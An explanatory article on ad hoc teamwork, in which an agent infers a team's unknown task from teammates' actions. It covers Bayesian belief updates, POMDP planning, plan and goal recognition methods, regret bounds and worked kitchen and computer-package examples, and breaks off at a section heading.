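# Inferring the Shared Task from Teammates' Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork

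## Joining a team whose task is unknown

Ad hoc teamwork is the artificial intelligence problem of building an agent that can cooperate with teammates it has not met, trained with or agreed a plan with. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program or a person. The ad hoc agent is the newcomer whose behavior the researchers design. In most research, it knows what the team is trying to achieve and only has to coordinate with its teammates. In the harder version, nobody has told it the task, so it must work out what the team is trying to do from how its teammates behave. This is called task inference.

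*Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (Bowling and McCracken, 2005) studied an early form of the problem in robot soccer, where a single player joins an existing team of strangers, each with its own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) generalized this to the challenge of creating an agent that collaborates efficiently and robustly with previously unknown teammates on tasks to which they can all contribute. Its opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several strangers rush to help with no common language and no idea who has a phone or knows first aid.

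They also proposed a test in which an evaluator draws a task from some domain, assembles a team that can do it to a minimum standard, and replaces a randomly chosen member with the candidate agent. The evaluator repeats this many times with two candidates, and the one with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. The other teammates stay as they are and need not know that they are on a team. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the question to language models, which have to adapt to one another in ordinary language without an agreed protocol.

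*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: the newcomer has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change how its teammates behave, and everyone has a common objective. Individual members may have other aims, so long as these do not conflict with the common one. The survey also lists the task itself first among the inputs the designer has at the outset. That is harmless in the park, where anyone can see that the cyclist needs help, but in many teams the task is harder to recognize.

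### Two unknowns, and a plan

*Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates' task* (Melo and Sardinha, 2015) splits the newcomer's work into task identification (working out what the team is trying to do), teammate identification (working out how these particular teammates go about it) and planning (deciding how to act given both).

Their running example separates the two unknowns. Two programs put together a computer package. One buys a display panel and assembles the monitor, and the other buys a motherboard and assembles the desktop machine. One program crashes and a general-purpose agent takes over, but nobody tells the replacement which program it is replacing. The job it has inherited is the task. The supplier the surviving program will buy from is part of its strategy, and it matters because two orders to the same supplier share one shipping charge. The company earns $6 a package only if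 the agents do the right jobs and use the same supplier. If they swap jobs but use the same supplier, it earns $4, because each job falls to the agent less suited to it. If they do the right jobs but buy the panel from supplier A and the motherboard from supplier B, it earns $1.

Most researchers took the task as known, partly to keep the problem manageable. Melo and Sardinha found that most earlier work concentrated on planning and simplified the rest of the problem away. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, give the same history: the first papers took both the team and the task as given, and identifying the team came later. The usual way of building these agents also encourages the assumption. A designer who trains an agent by trial and error with many simulated partners needs a score to train it on, and that score already defines the task. If the agent is then used on the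 same task, it never has to infer what the task is. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, still describe a single, fixed task as the assumption behind most current approaches.

The common objective is also a convention. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) point out in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* that the definition of ad hoc teamwork allows members to have different rewards, yet the vast majority of studies give everyone the same reward.

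Researchers now test task identification on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues ran separate experiments in which the team was fixed and the task unknown, the task fixed and the team unknown, and both unknown. This is a sensible way to find which part of a system fails, though the two unknowns are harder to separate outside the laboratory.

### Soup or salad

For example, a newcomer might join a cook who is already making either tomato soup or tomato salad, without being told which. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes, but the soup also needs a pot of hot stock and the salad needs washed lettuce. The newcomer can heat stock, wash lettuce or chop tomatoes. Stock is wasted if the dish is salad and lettuce is wasted if it is soup, while chopped tomatoes are useful either way.

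This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The two dishes form the hypothesis set, the tasks the newcomer considers possible. Each dish has a reward function, a rule that defines success by assigning a number to what happens. Under soup, hot stock earns points and lettuce earns none. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A best response is whatever does best given what the others do. If the cook is chopping and the dish is soup, the best response is probably to heat the stock. The newcomer's belief is the pair of probabilities it currently gives to soup and salad, say 50% each at the start.

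Bayes' rule tells the newcomer how to change that belief after seeing the cook do something. Take the old probability of each dish, multiply it by the probability that the cook would have done this if making that dish, and rescale so that the results add up to 100%. In symbols, with τ for a task, *a* for the teammate's action, *h* for what has happened so far and *b* for the belief:

b_new(τ) = P(a | τ, h) × b_old(τ) ÷ Σ P(a | τ′, h) × b_old(τ′)

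The sum in the denominator runs over all tasks in the hypothesis set. The rule is uncontroversial, but applying it is difficult because P(a | τ, h) has to come from a teammate model, an assumption about how the cook chooses actions given a dish.

Suppose the cook begins by chopping a tomato. An efficient cook making soup would usually put the stock on first, because it takes longest. If such a cook chops first on 20% of soup days and 90% of salad days, the belief that the dish is salad rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. But some cooks start by chopping whatever they are making. If this one chops first 90% of the time for either dish, the belief stays at 50%.

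A newcomer that doesn't know which sort of cook it has met must spread its belief over four combinations of dish and habit, at 25% each. After the tomato, "efficient cook, soup" drops to about 7% and the other three rise to about 31%. Salad and "always chops first" are now at 62% each. The action is evidence only against an efficient cook making soup, but it changes the newcomer's beliefs about both the dish and the cook. Melo and Sardinha had this entanglement in mind when they wrote that task identification will typically need some model of the teammates. Their computer example is an extreme case. The best reply to any purchase is the same whichever job the replacement has inherited, so the replacement learns nothing about the job from a surviving program that merely responds to the replacement's purchases.

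Physical limits, like habit, can explain behavior that might otherwise seem to reveal the task. Tisnikar and colleagues describe a household robot whose human partner keeps leaving it the bulky objects. The partner may be dividing the labor deliberately, or may be unable to lift them. Similarly, a cook who never touches the pot may be making salad, or may have a bad shoulder that makes the pot hard to lift.

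Experiments in *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) show how much the choice of model can matter. The paper gives the example of a person who leaves home for either the grocery or the office. Two routes to the grocery are equally short, but this person always takes the one through the park, to the north. If the person sets off east, an observer who assumes only that people take shortest routes can't tell where they are going, while an observer who knows the habit infers the office. In grid-world tests built on habits like this, programs that had learned from demonstrations how the agent behaves for each goal identified the goal almost perfectly. A program that assumed reward-maximizing behavior scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The grid was only nine squares by nine, with at most six goals, and the successful programs had seen demonstrations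 of those same habits. The results therefore show how much a wrong teammate model can reduce accuracy, but they are weaker evidence of how easy it is to learn the right one.

### The task as the hidden part of the state

The newcomer thinks there is a 62% chance that the team is making salad. Whether to wash lettuce now depends on how bad it would be to waste the lettuce and on how much more certain the newcomer will be about the task in a minute. The standard tool for such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

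A Markov decision process describes the world as a set of states. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means the agent does not see the whole state. It receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a belief about the rest.

Melo and Sardinha fit ad hoc teamwork into this form by making the task part of the state. The state combines the recent history of everyone's actions, which the ad hoc agent can see, with the task, which it cannot see and which never changes. The transition probabilities come from a teammate model, which gives the chance of each next action for each possible task. Every round, the agent acts, sees what its teammates did and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each task. Since it can see the recent history,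 it needs to keep only that history and the task probabilities.

The ad hoc agent also receives no payoff during the interaction, so it can learn about the task only from its teammates. It cannot, for example, try heating stock and see whether the score goes up.

Unlike a plain guess, a POMDP counts the better-informed choices that may follow an action as part of that action's value. Chopping tomatoes while watching the cook's next move can therefore be better than either gamble, without a special rule for caution. But POMDPs require a lot of computation, and no algorithm can solve every one exactly, so working systems approximate. Melo and Sardinha's agents are an early example.

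### Three related problems

Goal recognition is the inference problem closest to task inference. Elhadad and colleagues define it as using a partial sequence of observations to infer which of a finite set of candidate goals an agent is pursuing. Task inference also uses a list of candidates and needs a model of goal-directed behavior. But a goal recognizer only has to produce a label or a set of probabilities, and it does not have to help anyone. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, note that the field has largely treated the observer as passive. They let the observer act to get a better view, but they keep the "keyhole" assumption that the observed agent neither notices nor reacts to the observer.

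An ad hoc agent breaks that assumption as soon as it helps. If the agent puts the stock on, a cook making soup no longer has any reason to fetch the pot. A keyhole observer would count the cook's failure to fetch it as evidence that the cook is making salad.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior it assumes is optimal or nearly optimal. Melo and Sardinha describe their setting as close to IRL because in both, the learner has candidate reward functions and no feedback about which is right. In IRL, however, the demonstrator usually acts alone while the learner watches, whereas a teammate's actions depend on what the ad hoc agent has just done. IRL methods also typically work from complete demonstrations, but an ad hoc agent that waits for its teammates to finish the task is too late to help.

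In an assistance game, the observed person knows about the helper and has a reason to inform it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, and uses this setup to train a building assistant for Minecraft. The reward function depends on parameters θ that only the human sees at the start. If the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response means solving a POMDP with θ hidden, the same construction as before.

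*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave one of the original formulations of this problem and proved that acting as if alone is not, in general, the human's best policy. In the paper's office-supplies game, the human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48, a human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began with no idea of the values, and assumed it was watching someone act alone, would conclude only that paperclips are worth more and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. Making one item of each kind is worth 0.04 less to begin with, but it can signal that the human values the two almost equally. A robot that understands the signal then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

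Like task inference, assistance games involve a hidden reward and joint action, but they add an informed partner who may choose actions to reveal that reward. In ad hoc teamwork, the newcomer can't count on such a partner. There may be several teammates, some of them old software that nobody can change, and a teammate may not realize that the newcomer doesn't know the task.

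## How a teammate's action becomes evidence about the task

The newcomer's update depends on the likelihood, the probability of the cook's action given a dish. The tomato example used assumed likelihoods of 20% and 90%, but an agent that has just met its teammate needs a source for them. Goal recognizers differ mostly in which source they use.

Over a series of actions, the likelihoods multiply. If the newcomer starts with belief b_0 and sees actions a_1 to a_n, its belief in task τ becomes

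b_n(τ) = b_0(τ) × P(a_1 | τ, h_1) × … × P(a_n | τ, h_n) ÷ Z

Here h_i is everything that happened before action i, and Z again rescales the beliefs so they add up to 100%. Since Z is the same for every task, only the ratio between likelihoods matters. An action that is three times as likely under soup as under salad triples the odds of soup over salad, whether the two likelihoods are 90% and 30% or 3% and 1%.

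### Comparing the cost of plans

Most early recognizers compared behavior with a handwritten library of plans for each goal. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions leading to a goal. Its method keeps a goal only if at least one of the goal's lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the observed order. To check this, the planner finds the lowest cost of reaching the goal with and without requiring the plan to include those actions in that order. If the requirement raises the cost, the method rules out the goal.

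In one example, six lettered blocks are stacked in the order S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. A person wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees them lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick T up from the table. T is not in "year", and in "yeast" it is the bottom block, so it can stay on the table. Only a person building "tray" has a reason to pick it up again, so the rule correctly leaves "tray" as the only candidate.

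However, the 2009 rule assumes perfectly efficient behavior. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) gives the example of an agent that wanders across a grid and eventually reaches E, one of six possible destinations. Its path is not part of a shortest route to any of the six, so the rule would exclude them all, including E.

Their 2010 method gives each goal a likelihood instead of a yes or no. For a goal G and observed actions O, it compares the cheapest plan for G that includes O with the cheapest plan for G that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

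P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ))

The larger the rationality parameter β, the more reliably the agent is assumed to choose the more efficient plan. After six steps of the wandering path, Δ is about 3.2 for place A and 0.8 for place C. With β = 1, the likelihoods are about 4% for A and 30% for C. Both places remain possible, but the evidence favors C by more than seven to one.

The comparison with plans that avoid O matters even when the agent is efficient. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally first steps up, and its three possible destinations are up and to the left, straight up, and up and to the right. Stepping up is on a shortest route to all three, so the 2009 rule keeps them all and does not rank them. But an agent going to the left or right destination could have started sideways without lengthening its route, while one going straight up would have needed two extra moves to avoid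 stepping up first. With β at 1 and equal starting beliefs, the probability of the destination straight up rises to about 47%, and the other two fall to about 27% each.

The formula is still an approximation because it is based only on the optimal plan that includes the observed actions and the optimal plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four equally optimal plans and only one of them includes the observed actions, the formula gives a likelihood of 50%, although an agent choosing among the four at random would produce those actions only 25% of the time.

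It can also be slow, since it requires solving two planning problems for every candidate goal. In a block-stacking test with 20 possible words, an optimal planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per recognition problem. A quick, greedy planner took under a minute, but given only a tenth of the actions, it never had the right word among its top answers. In a kitchen test with three possible meals, the greedy planner took less than two seconds and had the right meal among its top answers 88% of the time given a tenth of the actions, and every time given half of them. These figures are rough, since each is an average over only 15 problems.

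### The calculation for soup and salad

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from individual actions instead of whole plans. They model the observed agent as a planner that usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one, and they use Bayes' rule to work backwards from its actions to its goal. The probability of action *a* under task τ is

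P(a | τ) = exp(β × Q(a, τ)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(a′, τ))

Q(a, τ) is the value of action a under task τ, including the reward the agent can expect afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions available at that moment. Researchers call this a softmax or Boltzmann model, or describe the agent as noisily rational.

Say the cook can go to the onions or to the lettuce. Going to the onions is worth 5 under soup and 4 under salad, since a salad can use some onion too. Going to the lettuce is worth 3 under soup and 5 under salad. The newcomer thinks the two dishes equally likely, and the cook goes to the onions. With β at 1:

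- Likelihood under soup: e^5 ÷ (e^5 + e^3) = 148.4 ÷ 168.5 = 0.88
- Likelihood under salad: e^4 ÷ (e^4 + e^5) = 54.6 ÷ 203.0 = 0.27
- New belief in soup: (0.5 × 0.88) ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77

If the newcomer thinks the cook is more reliable and sets β to 3, the same trip is much stronger evidence:

| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of onions under soup | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Likelihood of onions under salad | 0.27 | 0.047 |
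| Ratio of the two | 3.3 | 21 |
| Belief in soup after one trip | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Belief in soup after two trips | 0.91 | 0.998 |

The last row assumes that the second trip has the same values as the first, which may not be true. If one onion is enough for the salad, a second trip is worth less under salad than the first was, so it is even better evidence for soup.

A trip to the lettuce would be stronger evidence than a trip to the onions. With β at 1, going to the lettuce multiplies the odds of salad over soup by about six, while going to the onions multiplies the odds of soup over salad by only 3.3. This is because a cook making soup loses 2 points by going to the lettuce, but a cook making salad loses only 1 by going to the onions. In general, an action is good evidence for one task when a teammate doing any of the others would lose many points by taking it.

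The effect of β depends on the scale of the points. If every value in the example doubled, a β of 1 would give the same answers as a β of 2 does now, so a designer can't simply copy β from one problem to another.

### Why the model has to allow for mistakes

As β grows, the noisy planner approaches a strict best-response model, in which the cook always goes to the onions for soup and to the lettuce for salad. Under this model, a trip to the onions has probability zero if the dish is salad, so a single trip reduces the belief in salad to zero. Later updates multiply the old belief, so it stays at zero whatever the cook does next.

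Suppose the cook is making salad but goes to the onions by mistake, and the newcomer becomes certain of soup. When the cook then goes to the lettuce, that action is impossible under soup, so both dishes now have probability zero and the update divides zero by zero. With β at 3, the mistake lowers the probability of salad only to about 5%, and one trip to the lettuce brings it back to about 95%.

Setting β very low also causes problems. At zero, every action is equally likely under every task, so the newcomer learns nothing. A designer who picks β in advance has to trade faster inference against the ability to recover from a teammate's mistake, although an agent can also estimate β while it watches.

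### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues tested their model against human judgments in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C, and were told that it was an alien heading for one of them. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. The 99 clips varied the dot's path, the position of C and whether the maze's middle wall had a gap. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

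The table shows the correlation between the average human ratings and each of four models, where 1 is a perfect match. Three are inverse planning models that make different assumptions about goals, and the fourth is a simple rule that uses only the latest move.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
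| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The inverse planning models' best correlation with people's ratings in the first experiment was 0.97, but the latest-move rule reached 0.96 because the latest move already points to the right answer in most clips. Better evidence comes from clips where the alien, shown as a dot, had gone around a wall with a gap in it, and its latest steps fit goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because an alien going to B would have used the gap. Unlike the latest-move rule, the inverse planning models reproduced this preference.

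In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal matched people best with β at 0.5, while the model with changeable goals did best at 2. Detours can only be noise in the fixed-goal model, and a lower β allows for more noise. A low estimate of β can therefore mean either that the teammate is unreliable or that the observer's list of possible goals is missing the teammate's real one.

These experiments measured agreement with human observers, not accuracy about the goal. The mazes were also tiny, and the participants knew the possible destinations. But the results support the basic idea that people weigh what an agent did against what it could have done instead.

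### Early actions and prior beliefs

A teammate's first actions are often consistent with several tasks. Baker and colleagues mention a head chef who sends a line cook for two eggs, which helps with both a frittata and a soufflé. If the chef is equally likely to request two eggs for either dish, the request gives no evidence about which of the two the chef is making, however rational the chef is. In the maze, people likewise gave A and B similar ratings while the dot was on a path that was essentially the shortest way to both.

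How long several tasks remain possible depends on how much they overlap. In their 2009 tests, Ramírez and Geffner counted how many goals remained after an observer had seen different fractions of an efficient plan. With about 20 possible words to build from blocks, ten remained after a tenth of the actions and two after half. With ten possible sets of package deliveries, only two or three remained after a tenth, because the actions revealed more about the goal.

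Even these numbers are probably too optimistic for an ad hoc agent. The researchers drew the visible actions at random from the whole plan, so a tenth of the actions could include a revealing one from near the end. A newcomer that has seen a tenth of the actions has seen the first tenth, when the tasks usually look most alike.

Until the teammate does something distinctive, the newcomer has to rely on its prior, the belief it held before seeing anything. Suppose the kitchen makes salad on 80% of days. With β at 1, one trip to the onions raises the probability of soup from 20% to only 45%, so salad is still the better guess. A second trip raises it to 73%. With even priors, the probabilities after one and two trips were 77% and 91%. The prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but help is often most useful early, before the newcomer has seen much.

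Ramírez and Geffner used equal priors in their 2010 tests, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms. A real newcomer would usually do better to base its priors on what it knows about the kitchen, as long as it doesn't set any dish's prior to zero. A zero prior has the same effect as a strict teammate model, in that no later action can raise the dish's probability above zero.

### Learning the answer from examples

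A classifier can infer the goal without computing the likelihood. It learns from many action sequences with known goals, then takes a new sequence and outputs a score for each goal. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022) introduced one such system, GRNet, which trains a separate recurrent neural network for each domain. The network reads actions one after another. If there are no recordings to learn from, a planner can generate examples. Running the trained network is usually much faster than planning, and GRNet was also more accurate than a leading recognizer in benchmarks from six domains.

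GRNet was designed to give one answer after seeing all the available actions. In *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning*, Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2025) built a successor, CLERNet, that gives a new answer after every action. Its training labels connect each action to the parts of the goal it serves, even indirectly. In the kitchen, fetching a pot would be labeled "soup" because the cook needs the pot to heat the stock. On several benchmarks, CLERNet was generally faster and more accurate than the previous best online method.

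A classifier's output includes a prior, because the network learns how common each goal was in its training data as well as how people pursue it. A network trained in a kitchen that mostly makes salad will tend to overestimate the chance that the goal is salad in a kitchen that makes it less often, unless someone corrects for the difference. The programs that Elhadad and colleagues trained on demonstrations avoid this problem, since they learn how an agent behaves for each goal and keep the prior separate.

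Learned recognizers also need large training sets. *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Olivato, Chiari and colleagues, 2026) calls this their main disadvantage compared with planning, and proposes a training method that needs fewer examples. The problem seems worse in ad hoc teamwork because a newcomer by definition has no recordings of its teammates, so it depends on them behaving like the ones in its training set. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (2025) also notes that learned recognizers often can't show why they chose a goal.

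### How fast and accurate are current recognizers?

An online recognizer must reach the right answer early and finish computing it before it is out of date. Serina and colleagues note that planner-based methods can take minutes, during which the observed agent may perform several more actions.

*Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) compares recognition times on maps from the video game StarCraft, where an agent moves continuously towards one of several places. A method that called a planner again at each observation took about 12,000 seconds, or more than three hours. The paper's own method, which calculates likely routes in advance and compares the agent's path with them, took 0.03 seconds after about five and a half minutes of preparation.

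The fast method was slightly more accurate than the slow one, at 86% compared with 85%. Tesch and colleagues put more weight on precision, the share of predicted goals that were correct, because an imbalance in the data affects accuracy. Precision was 51% for the fast method and 39% for the slow one. Speed is therefore no longer the obstacle in this kind of problem, but roughly half of the fast method's predicted goals were still wrong. Its speed advantage was much smaller on symbolic planning problems, where the fast method took about 10 seconds, compared with 80 for repeated planning.

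One of the quickest methods for symbolic problems uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must contain. Heating stock might be a landmark for soup. The recognizer scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks observed so far and picks the goal with the highest score. The method needs no planner during recognition and no model of mistakes, but it doesn't produce a real likelihood.

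*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with language models that had no special training for the task. The problems came from four planning domains and had about 14 candidate goals on average. The table shows how often each system ranked the right goal first, counting ties.

| Share of actions seen | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Seconds per problem |
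|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% | 3–4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% | 98–134 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% | 15–17 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% | 9–11 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that ran on the researchers' own computer, appears to do best when only 10% of the actions are visible. But it named almost five goals on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. When Gusmão and colleagues divided the credit by the number of goals named, the landmark method led 39% to 28%. With all the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B was slightly ahead on this measure too, 94% to 89%.

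GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, did worse when given 30% of the actions than when given 10%. It narrowed its answer from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and often dropped the right one. GPT-4o barely improved between the smallest and largest shares of actions in the table. Gusmão and colleagues interpret this as the model relying on prior knowledge about which goals are likely and making little use of the evidence. They found that all the language models they tested were overconfident when evidence was sparse.

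Some of these failures may come from the test. The prompt left out that actions could be missing from the sequence, and the models sometimes treated the gaps as illegal moves. The models also had to give their scores before their explanation. But even when every action was visible, GPT-5.4 missed more than a fifth of the problems. The results are a reason to check that a language model updates its belief as a teammate acts, but they aren't good evidence of what newer models could do with a better prompt.

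The landmark method's own scores may be too high for teams of strangers, where a newcomer can't choose which plan its teammate will follow. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard test sets are biased because similar planners generated them, and that they don't test whether a recognizer can identify the same goal from different plans. The researchers generated five plans for each goal and tested the landmark method on all of them. With a tenth of the actions visible, its precision was 57% if it only had to recognize the goal from at least one of the five plans, but 13% if it had to recognize the goal from all five. Precision on the stricter test rose to 54% with half the actions visible and 93% with all of them visible.

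## Inferring the task while acting with a teammate

Unlike a goal recognizer, which can just watch the cook, an ad hoc agent has to cook while it infers the task, and its actions change what the cook does next. Melo and Sardinha were the first to treat this version of the problem explicitly.

The method represents each task as a fully cooperative matrix game. Both agents choose an action at the same time, and a table gives the team's payoff for each pair of actions. The newcomer has one table for every task in its hypothesis set but doesn't know which table applies. The agents repeat the same game for many rounds, and the newcomer sees its teammate's actions but never a payoff. If there are several teammates, the method treats them as one teammate with a longer list of actions.

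The teammate knows the task. Before each round, it looks at the newcomer's last N actions, assumes the newcomer will keep choosing them in the same proportions, and picks the action with the highest average payoff. In this model the teammate never makes mistakes, but when several actions are equally good, it may choose any of them.

### One expert per task

One of Melo and Sardinha's two algorithms comes from online learning, where a program combines the forecasts of several "experts" and gradually gives more weight to the accurate ones. The algorithm has one expert per task. The soup expert predicts the cook's next action as if the dish were soup, giving equal probability to each of the cook's best responses. It also computes the newcomer's best responses to the cook's last N actions.

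The newcomer averages the experts according to their weights and finds the most probable pair of actions, one for itself and one for the teammate. It carries out its own half of the pair and compares the other half with what the teammate actually does. The weight of the expert for task τ is

w(τ) = exp(−η × L(τ))

L(τ) is the expert's total loss so far. An expert's loss in each round is the probability it placed on actions the teammate did not take, so a fully confident prediction has a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The step size η sets how quickly errors reduce the expert's weight, and it shrinks over the rounds.

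These weights never permanently rule out a task, whereas a Bayesian belief based on the same strict teammate model can. With two tasks, a completely wrong first prediction multiplies the soup expert's weight by about 0.31, but the weight can recover if the expert's later predictions are better than the other expert's.

### What the regret bound covers

Regret is the newcomer's total prediction loss minus that of the best expert. For n rounds and M tasks, Melo and Sardinha's first theorem says that it is at most

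√((n ÷ 2) × ln M)

Over 100 rounds, this is a regret of 5.9 errors for two tasks and 14 for fifty. The regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, and total regret rises only slowly as more tasks are added to the hypothesis set.

The constant in Melo and Sardinha's bound is slightly too small. They state the bound for every n, using a step size that doesn't depend on when the game ends. For two experts it comes to 0.589√n. But Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than about 0.653√n without knowing the length of the game in advance. The theorem's proof uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. The practical conclusion still holds because, as Harvey and colleagues note, versions of the algorithm with a suitable step size guarantee √(n × ln M) at every n, which is 8.3 errors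 for two tasks over 100 rounds and 20 for fifty.

A more serious limit is that the bound takes the history as fixed. It compares the newcomer with an expert predicting the same sequence of actions. But if the newcomer had followed that expert from the start, the teammate would have seen different actions and responded differently. Melo and Sardinha acknowledge this and call their bound somewhat misleading.

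*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an extreme example. The opponent reacts only to the player's first move. If that move is wrong, the player loses a point in every later round whatever it does. The player's ordinary regret is zero because no other choice in those later rounds would have helped, even though a different first move would have avoided every loss. The paper therefore defines policy regret, which compares the player's loss with what it would have lost if it had followed an alternative strategy from the start and the opponent had reacted to that strategy.

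They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, n, against every opponent with unlimited memory. If a teammate remembers only the last N actions, though, the player can hold each choice for a block of rounds longer than that memory and learn from each block's average result. This turns a regret bound of order √n into a policy regret bound of order n^(2/3). Learning is slower, but policy regret accounts for how the teammate would have responded to different choices. In Melo and Sardinha's setting, however, the newcomer never sees a payoff, so even this bound would guarantee only good predictions.

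### Planning with a belief

Melo and Sardinha's other algorithm is the POMDP with the task as the hidden part of the state. It accounts for how the newcomer's actions will affect the teammate, and it can start from unequal priors over tasks. If a task gives the teammate k best responses, each has likelihood 1/k, and every other action has likelihood zero.

In each round the newcomer again chooses an action and predicts its teammate's. Its planning reward combines the task payoff with a penalty for wrong predictions. Melo and Sardinha also tested agents that used only one part of this reward. The agent rewarded only for prediction ignored the payoff and chose actions that made its teammate easy to predict. When only the payoff counted, the agent's predictions were essentially random. The agent with the combined reward did best on both payoff and prediction.

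They used an approximate solver called Perseus to find a plan. Perseus samples a limited set of beliefs and computes plan values for those (Ribeiro, 2025, *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments*).

The main drawback is the number of states. The planner has to cover every possible history of the last N joint actions, and the number of histories is the number of possible joint actions raised to the power N. Two agents with four actions each have 16 possible joint actions, so a three-step memory gives 4,096 histories, each paired with every possible task. All this planning happens before the newcomer joins the team.

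Melo and Sardinha prove in their second theorem that the POMDP approach is also "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall per round, compared with the same planner when it knows the task, goes to zero as long as the true task had a starting probability above zero. They don't prove a rate, but they conjecture that total regret grows only like log n. The proof relies on a Bayesian learner's forecasts becoming as good as those of someone who knows the truth, though their own example shows that good forecasts are not always enough.

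### Two jobs with the same best responses

In the computer-package example, the newcomer has replaced a program whose job was to build either monitors or desktop machines. Supplier A charges $10 for a panel, $7 for a motherboard and $2 for shipping. Supplier B charges $7 for either part and $5 for shipping. The package sells for $25, and swapping jobs adds $2 to the cost. If both agents buy the same part, there is no package to sell and the company loses what it spent.

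The table gives the company's payoff in dollars. The first number in each cell applies if the newcomer's job is monitors, and the second if it is desktops.

| Newcomer buys | Teammate: panel, A | Teammate: panel, B | Teammate: motherboard, A | Teammate: motherboard, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, A | −22 / −22 | −24 / −24 | 6 / 4 | 1 / −1 |
| Panel, B | −24 / −24 | −19 / −19 | 4 / 2 | 6 / 4 |
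| Motherboard, A | 4 / 6 | 2 / 4 | −16 / −16 | −21 / −21 |
| Motherboard, B | −1 / 1 | 4 / 6 | −21 / −21 | −19 / −19 |

For both jobs, the teammate's best response is to buy the other part from the newcomer's supplier. The two experts therefore always make the same prediction, so their relative weights never change.

So a newcomer can predict its teammate perfectly and still not know the task. Worse, the teammate will adapt to the newcomer even when the newcomer is doing the wrong job. If the newcomer's real job is desktops but it keeps buying panels, the teammate will keep buying motherboards, and the pair will earn $4 a round instead of $6. Neither can do better by changing its purchase alone, so nothing in the teammate's behavior looks wrong.

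Melo and Sardinha ran 1,000 trials of 100 rounds for teammates that remembered one, two or three of the newcomer's actions. They also tested a planner that knew the task and an ordinary reinforcement learner that didn't. Only the reinforcement learner received the payoffs as feedback. The table shows average total payoffs.

| Agent | One-step memory | Two-step memory | Three-step memory |
|---|---|---|---|
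| POMDP | 571 | 571 | 572 |
| Online learning | 506 | 504 | 498 |
| Planner that knows the task | 523 | 531 | 541 |
| Reinforcement learner | 427 | 273 | −113 |

The online learner scored about as well as expected for an agent that coordinates quickly but ends up in the right job only half the time. Knowing the task didn't help with prediction either. With one-step memory, the online learner's total loss averaged 1.50, while a version that knew the task averaged 1.51.

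### Explaining the POMDP agent's lead

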